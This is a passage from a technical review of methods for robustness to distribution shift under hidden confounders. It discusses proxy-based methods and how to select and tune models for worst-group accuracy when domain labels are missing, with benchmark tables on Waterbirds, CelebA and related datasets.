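*Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders* (Prashant, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) removes the need for concepts. Its method requires either a single discrete proxy or several source datasets, only one of which has labels. It trains one expert model per hidden group and changes the experts' weights when given a batch of test inputs.

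In place of concepts, they assume that for every hidden group some inputs reveal membership with probability at least η, where η is above one half. The error in recovering the groups is at most proportional to

$$\frac{1-\eta}{2\eta-1},$$

which is 0.01 for η = 0.99, 0.125 for η = 0.9 and 2 for η = 0.6. Prashant and colleagues argue that η approaches 1 when the inputs have many informative dimensions. But if almost every input reveals its group, the best prediction for an input hardly depends on how common the groups are, and there is little left to adapt. The method is most useful when some inputs are clear and many are ambiguous.

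The proxy may be too coarse. Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues (2026), in *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies*, give the example of an inspector who rates drone manufacturers but cannot tell some quality levels apart. They combine the levels that produce the same ratings into one class and require the source domains to mix these classes in sufficiently different ways. They also choose which proxy values to request and use a few labelled target examples.

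Combining levels is harmless only if the mix within a class doesn't affect the outcome. If two quality levels get the same rating but have different flight times, predictions can still be wrong for a new manufacturer with a different mix. One of Rahiminasab and colleagues' simulations has this problem because hidden values with the same proxy distribution lead to different outcomes. Under the largest shift in that simulation, their method had a squared error of 0.40, compared with 1.09 for Tsai and colleagues' method and 0.73 for training on a few target labels. The target labels may account for part of the gain. On data based on US census records, where the hidden variable was also simulated, the corresponding errors were much closer, at 0.132, 0.150 and 0.158.

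The proxy methods differ in how much they require from the target domain:

| Method | Domain labels in training | Data from the target domain |
|---|---|---|
| Oberst and colleagues, one or two proxies | No | None |
| Oberst and colleagues, targeted | No | Mean and variance of the proxies |
| Alabdulmohsin and colleagues | No | Unlabelled inputs |
| Tsai and colleagues, with concepts | No | Unlabelled inputs with proxies and concepts |
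| Tsai and colleagues, several domains | Yes | Unlabelled inputs with proxies |
| Prashant and colleagues, one proxy | No | Unlabelled inputs, at test time |
| Prashant and colleagues, several sources | Yes | Unlabelled inputs, at test time |
| Rahiminasab and colleagues | Yes | Inputs, some proxies and a few labels |

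## How can a model be chosen and tested without domain labels?

Choosing a model without domain labels is hard for the same reason as training one. Ordinary validation data share the training correlations, so they favour models that use style features. Suppose the background matches the bird in 95% of images. A model that uses only the background is right 95% of the time, while one that uses only the bird might be right 90% of the time on any background. A random validation split favours the background model, even though it misclassifies every waterbird on land.

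The table shows the same conflict in the percentage accuracy of trained models. The CelebA figures come from *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025), and the others come from Creager and colleagues.

| Dataset | ERM, average | GroupDRO, average | ERM, worst group | GroupDRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3 | 96.6 | 60.3 | 84.6 |
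| CelebA | 95.1 | 91.4 | 62.6 | 89.0 |
| CivilComments | 92.0 | 89.0 | 61.6 | 69.8 |

Anyone choosing by average accuracy would pick ERM all three times. But accuracy on a small group can be low even when the average is high. If the average is a and a group makes up a share π of the data, the group's accuracy could be as low as 1 − (1 − a)/π, or zero if that number is negative. With an average of 97.3%, accuracy on a group that makes up 10% of the data could be as low as 73%. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training images, so a model could misclassify all of them and still average 98.8%.

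More validation data of the same kind would not help. ColoredMNIST and its mirror image, MCOLOR, have the same pooled distribution, so a selection rule that uses only pooled images and labels must choose the same model for both, and that model will be wrong for one of them. Selection therefore needs outside knowledge too.

### Training, tuning and testing

Researchers use group labels to train, tune and test models. GroupDRO needs them for training. EIIL and Just Train Twice (JTT) instead infer groups from a first model's mistakes, but researchers usually still tune these methods with group labels. Some methods also fit part of the model, such as its last layer, to labelled validation data, which is a form of training. Wang and colleagues separate these from methods that use the validation data only to choose between models.

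The next table gives published worst-group accuracy, averaged over Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, in per cent.

| Method | Use of group labels before the final test | Average |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 59.1 |
| XRM with GroupDRO | None | 83.1 |
| EIIL | Tuning | 76.3 |
| JTT | Tuning | 79.0 |
| GroupDRO | Training and tuning | 83.4 |
| Deep feature reweighting | Fitting the last layer and tuning | 83.8 |
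| ProME | Fitting the last layer and tuning | 87.0 |

XRM tunes its settings by counting how many training labels its two networks have changed, and it nearly matches GroupDRO. This is encouraging for tuning without domain labels, although the figures compared come from papers with different protocols.

The final test is harder without domain labels. To measure a group's accuracy to within about 5 points when it is near 80%, we need roughly 250 labelled examples from that group. Blond men make up 0.85% of the CelebA training images, so a random sample would need about 29,000 photographs to contain that many. Looking for blond men deliberately takes much less work, but it requires knowing which group to look for.

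Tuning has the same problem. If the 1,199 validation images of Waterbirds had the training proportions, only about 14 would show waterbirds on land. An accuracy of 80% on those images would have a standard error of 11 percentage points, which is larger than many of the differences between methods. The actual validation set has balanced backgrounds, which gives the analyst information that a random split would lack.

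### Labels behind label-free results

On CivilComments, Creager and colleagues tuned every method, including ERM and EIIL, by worst-group validation accuracy. EIIL did not use group labels in training, but the choice of its reference model depended on them. In other experiments, Creager and colleagues reused settings that earlier researchers had found with limited validation samples, and they call the resulting picture of invariant learning optimistic.

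EIIL's lead over ERM on Waterbirds disappeared when Huang and colleagues tuned both methods on data that resembled the training data. Other differences between the experiments may explain part of that reversal.

The practice continues in recent work. Park and colleagues introduce SCER, which uses group labels to estimate how the average features of one class differ between domains, and penalizes a classifier for relying on that difference. They compare it with about twenty methods, including some designed to work without group labels, and select the version of each with the best worst-group accuracy. This makes the comparison between methods fair, but it overestimates how well the label-free ones would do in practice.

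Some methods may have used more labels than their descriptions suggest. Park and colleagues list ReWeight, which gives more weight to rare classes, among the methods that need no group labels for training or validation. On their version of ColoredMNIST, it reached 73.4% worst-group accuracy, compared with 30.9% for ERM. The two classes are almost equally common in that dataset, so weighting by class would change little. The weights were almost certainly based on groups, which fits the paper's statement that all methods had access to group annotations.

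Park and colleagues also ran SCER on environments inferred by EIIL, to simulate having no domain labels. Accuracy on ColoredMNIST was 72.6%, compared with 68.2% for GroupDRO on the inferred environments and 58.5% for IRM. The standard deviations were 5.5 points for SCER and 7.0 for GroupDRO, so SCER's lead over GroupDRO is weak evidence that it performs better. They divided the dataset into 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, with no validation set. They must therefore have chosen the settings using the training data, the test data or another experiment, and only using the training data would truly simulate the problem.

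### How large should the CoRe penalty be?

CoRe penalizes differences between predictions for the same object. Its tuning rule is to use the largest penalty weight λ before the validation loss rises considerably. This gives the most protection for a chosen loss of ordinary accuracy. The rule requires no domain labels, but the analyst has to decide what counts as a considerable rise.

The linear example from the section on confounded groups illustrates that decision. The table covers the case where only style varies within groups, with a within-group variance of 1. It gives the squared error on ordinary validation data and after the style feature shifts by 2 units.

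| λ | Validation loss | Rise in validation loss | Loss after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | – | 0.778 |
| 1 | 0.360 | 8% | 0.520 |
| 4 | 0.421 | 26% | 0.455 |
| 10 | 0.459 | 38% | 0.467 |
| 100 | 0.495 | 49% | 0.495 |

A shift of Δ adds Δ²w² to the loss, where w is the weight on style. CoRe's penalty adds λτ²w², where τ² is the within-group variance of style. The two terms are equal when λ = Δ²/τ², so if τ² = 1, the best λ for a shift of 2 units is 4. An analyst who sets λ by how much extra validation loss they will tolerate is therefore guessing the size of the future shift. For example, an analyst who tolerates a 10% rise would stop near λ = 1, which suits a shift of about 1 unit.

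The rule usefully compensates when style varies less within groups. The same λ then has less effect and the validation loss rises more slowly, so the rule chooses a larger λ. In this example, the resulting model is the same, provided that style varies at least a little within groups and the core feature does not vary within them.

When the core feature does vary, the rule can fail badly. In the example where the patient's disease changes between scans while the scanner stays the same, setting λ = 10 raises the validation loss by 29%, about as much as λ = 4 does in the table. But the loss after the shift is 1.198, compared with 0.778 without any penalty, because CoRe has mainly removed the core feature. The rise in validation loss shows that the model has lost useful information, but not whether that information came from the core feature or from style.

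The tolerance also matters in the CoRe experiments. An analyst willing to lose at most 5 points on the unshifted test would have rejected the model for compressed photographs grouped by person, even though it cut the error on the shifted test by 37 points. The value of λ mattered less, since a wide range of penalties beat the pooled estimator in both the gender experiment and the experiment with ten people per training set.

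We can also measure the ratio of within-group to between-group variance for the pooled model and the CoRe model on held-out groups from new people. If the ratio is much larger for the pooled model, that model probably relies on style. If it is small for both, style features that vary within groups probably matter little. This check works only for style that varies within the held-out groups, so it would miss a hospital token that appears in all of a patient's scans.

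### Validation on inferred groups

Another option is to infer the groups in the validation data and select the model with the highest accuracy on its worst group. Garg and colleagues do this for neural classification trees, a method that splits each class into an easy branch and a hard branch. During training, examples that the model classifies correctly go to the easy branch, and those it misclassifies go to the hard branch. At validation, the model predicts a branch for each image, and the pseudo worst-group accuracy is its lowest accuracy on any branch.

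Garg and colleagues use this number to choose learning rates, other settings and the depth of the tree. A deeper tree has to stay within a margin of the best score so far:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Here p is the best score and n is the number of images in the worst branch. With p = 0.82 and n = 100, a deeper tree can score up to 7.5 points lower and still pass. The margin prevents small random drops from ending the search, but it can also accept a tree that really is worse.

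The pseudo score differs from true worst-group accuracy. Each branch belongs to a class, and its accuracy is the share of images sent there that really have that class. True worst-group accuracy is the lowest share of images classified correctly in any known group. A model could misclassify most waterbirds on land by sending them to a landbird branch, yet still have high accuracy in its hard waterbird branch because the few images sent there were nearly all waterbirds.

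Garg and colleagues therefore used rank correlation to check whether the two scores rank the stages of training in the same order. A value of 1 means perfect agreement.

| Dataset | Rank correlation with true worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.92 |
| Coloured digits, five classes | 0.90 |
| Waterbirds | 0.87 |
| Skin lesions | 0.71 |
| Digits with few 8s | 0.43 |

The CelebA result is the most convincing because CelebA's standard validation set has roughly natural group proportions. Waterbirds and the coloured digits have validation sets without the training correlation, which makes selection easier. The score did worst on the digits with few 8s, where the model often recognized the rare 8s early and sent them to the easy branch.

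With this tuning, the trees reached 88.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA. Deep feature reweighting, which uses labelled validation data, reached 92.1% and 86.9%. The gaps of 4.1 and 0.8 points only roughly indicate how much accuracy is lost without labels, because the methods also differ. Choosing the depth this way lost little accuracy even where the score worked poorly. On the digits with few 8s, the chosen trees averaged 93.7%, compared with 94.4% if every tree had stopped after one split.

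Validation on inferred groups depends on the assumptions used to infer them. If we divided the validation data by a colour-based model's mistakes, we would choose a shape-based model on both ColoredMNIST and MCOLOR, and fail on MCOLOR just as EIIL did.

### Holding out a site or a period

If the data record sites or dates, we can train on some sites or earlier years and validate on the rest. This assumes that the shift at test time will resemble the shift between training and validation. WILDS, a collection of datasets with realistic shifts, takes this approach. Creager and colleagues say its validation data have the kind of shift expected at test time but do not reproduce the test distribution. They suggest using such data to pick a reference model for EIIL whose performance drops sharply between training and validation.

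We can still choose the wrong model when we validate on a held-out domain. If we train on one of the two ColoredMNIST training environments and validate on the other, a colour-based model scores 80% or 90%, depending on which environment is held out, and a shape-based model scores 75%. We would therefore choose the colour-based model, which fails at test time. As in training, the change in accuracy between environments is more informative than the accuracy in either one.

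Splitting the data by time period is often possible because timestamps are common. A hospital that replaced its scanner in March could train on images from before March and validate on later ones. If the mix of patients changed at the same time, either change could explain a drop in accuracy. If nothing important changed between the periods, the later images are only an ordinary validation set.

How much is lost by validating without domain labels depends on how well the held-out shift matches the future one, so no single figure applies. The loss can matter a great deal, as with the liver MRI model, whose failure appeared only when one scanner was held out.

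### ProME's selection rule

ProME, which infers environments from an early stage of training, selects its final model in three steps:

1. Save the network at fixed points in training, and also save the version with the best worst-group accuracy on labelled validation data.
2. Freeze each saved network and refit its last layer on the validation data, with equal total weight on every group.
3. Choose the network and last layer with the best worst-group accuracy on the same validation data.

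Wang and colleagues argue that ranking networks before refitting can reject one that has good features but a biased last layer. Across the four versions they compared on Waterbirds, refitting shrank the range of worst-group accuracy from 12.2 points to 1.25. This supports ranking after refitting, but by then the choice between those versions hardly mattered.

Choosing among several saved networks helped on CelebA. A single network reached 86.9% worst-group accuracy after refitting, the best of those saved at fixed points reached 89.3%, and the best from a random selection reached 89.9%. The fixed points therefore seem unimportant.

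The rule depends heavily on group labels. It also scores each last layer on the same data used to fit it, which makes the validation score too optimistic and could favour a network that overfits a small group. Wang and colleagues use cross-validation only to set the strength of the penalty on the last layer's weights. The reported test results are not inflated in this way because the test images are separate.

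In another experiment, Wang and colleagues refitted the last layer on group-balanced training data instead of the labelled validation images. Worst-group accuracy fell from 92.5% to 73.8% on Waterbirds and from 89.4% to 87.6% on CelebA. The smallest training group has 56 images in Waterbirds and 1,387 in CelebA. This version still needs group labels, so the 18.7-point drop on Waterbirds measures the value of separate, better-balanced images rather than the full loss of accuracy from having no labels.

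### Gains over ERM under equal tuning

Creager and colleagues cite DomainBed, a 2021 benchmark by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, for the finding that invariant learners do not consistently beat ERM. The benchmark tuned each method's settings by random search. *Change Is Hard* by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) later compared methods under shifts in the proportions of subgroups. Park and colleagues reuse its results as baselines for their own method. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, and every method was tuned using worst-group validation accuracy.

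| Method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 69.1 | 62.6 | 82.6 |
| JTT | No | 72.0 | 70.0 | 83.6 |
| LfF | No | 75.2 | 53.0 | 73.1 |
| IRM | Yes | 74.5 | 63.0 | 83.0 |
| GroupDRO | Yes | 78.6 | 89.0 | 85.6 |
| Deep feature reweighting | Last layer only | 91.0 | 90.4 | 85.4 |

The methods that train without group labels gain little over ERM or do worse, even though they used labels for tuning. JTT beats ERM by 1.0 to 7.4 points, and its CelebA result has a standard deviation of 10.2 points. LfF gains 6 points on Waterbirds but loses almost 10 on each of the other two datasets. The methods with large gains fit at least the last layer with group labels, but they gain only about 3 points on MetaShift, where ERM already does fairly well.

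The same results give a rough idea of how much worst-group accuracy is lost by choosing between methods on average accuracy. On CelebA, mixup, which trains on blends of two images, had the highest average accuracy in that comparison, at 95.4%. Its worst-group accuracy was 57.8%, almost 33 points below that of deep feature reweighting. On MetaShift, the loss from choosing by average accuracy was only 1.3 points.

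JTT looks much better in comparisons that collect published results. It leads ERM on Waterbirds by 11.8 points in Wang and colleagues' table and by 23.4 points in Garg and colleagues' table, compared with 2.9 points under common tuning. JTT scores 86.7% in both tables, but ERM scores 74.9% in the first and 63.3% in the second. Much of JTT's apparent gain therefore depends on which ERM result it is compared with.

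The 2025 and 2026 comparisons still mostly use ResNet-50 for photographs and BERT for text, both small by current standards. With BERT and common tuning, GroupDRO raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 70.6% on CivilComments and from 66.8% to 76.0% on MultiNLI. Larger pretrained models don't remove the problem. With the CLIP features that Bai and colleagues used, ERM still trailed GroupDRO by 27 points in worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. But the gains from special training can be small. With a larger CLIP model, logit attribution matching scored only 1.6 points higher on wildlife photographs than adding altered copies of the images.
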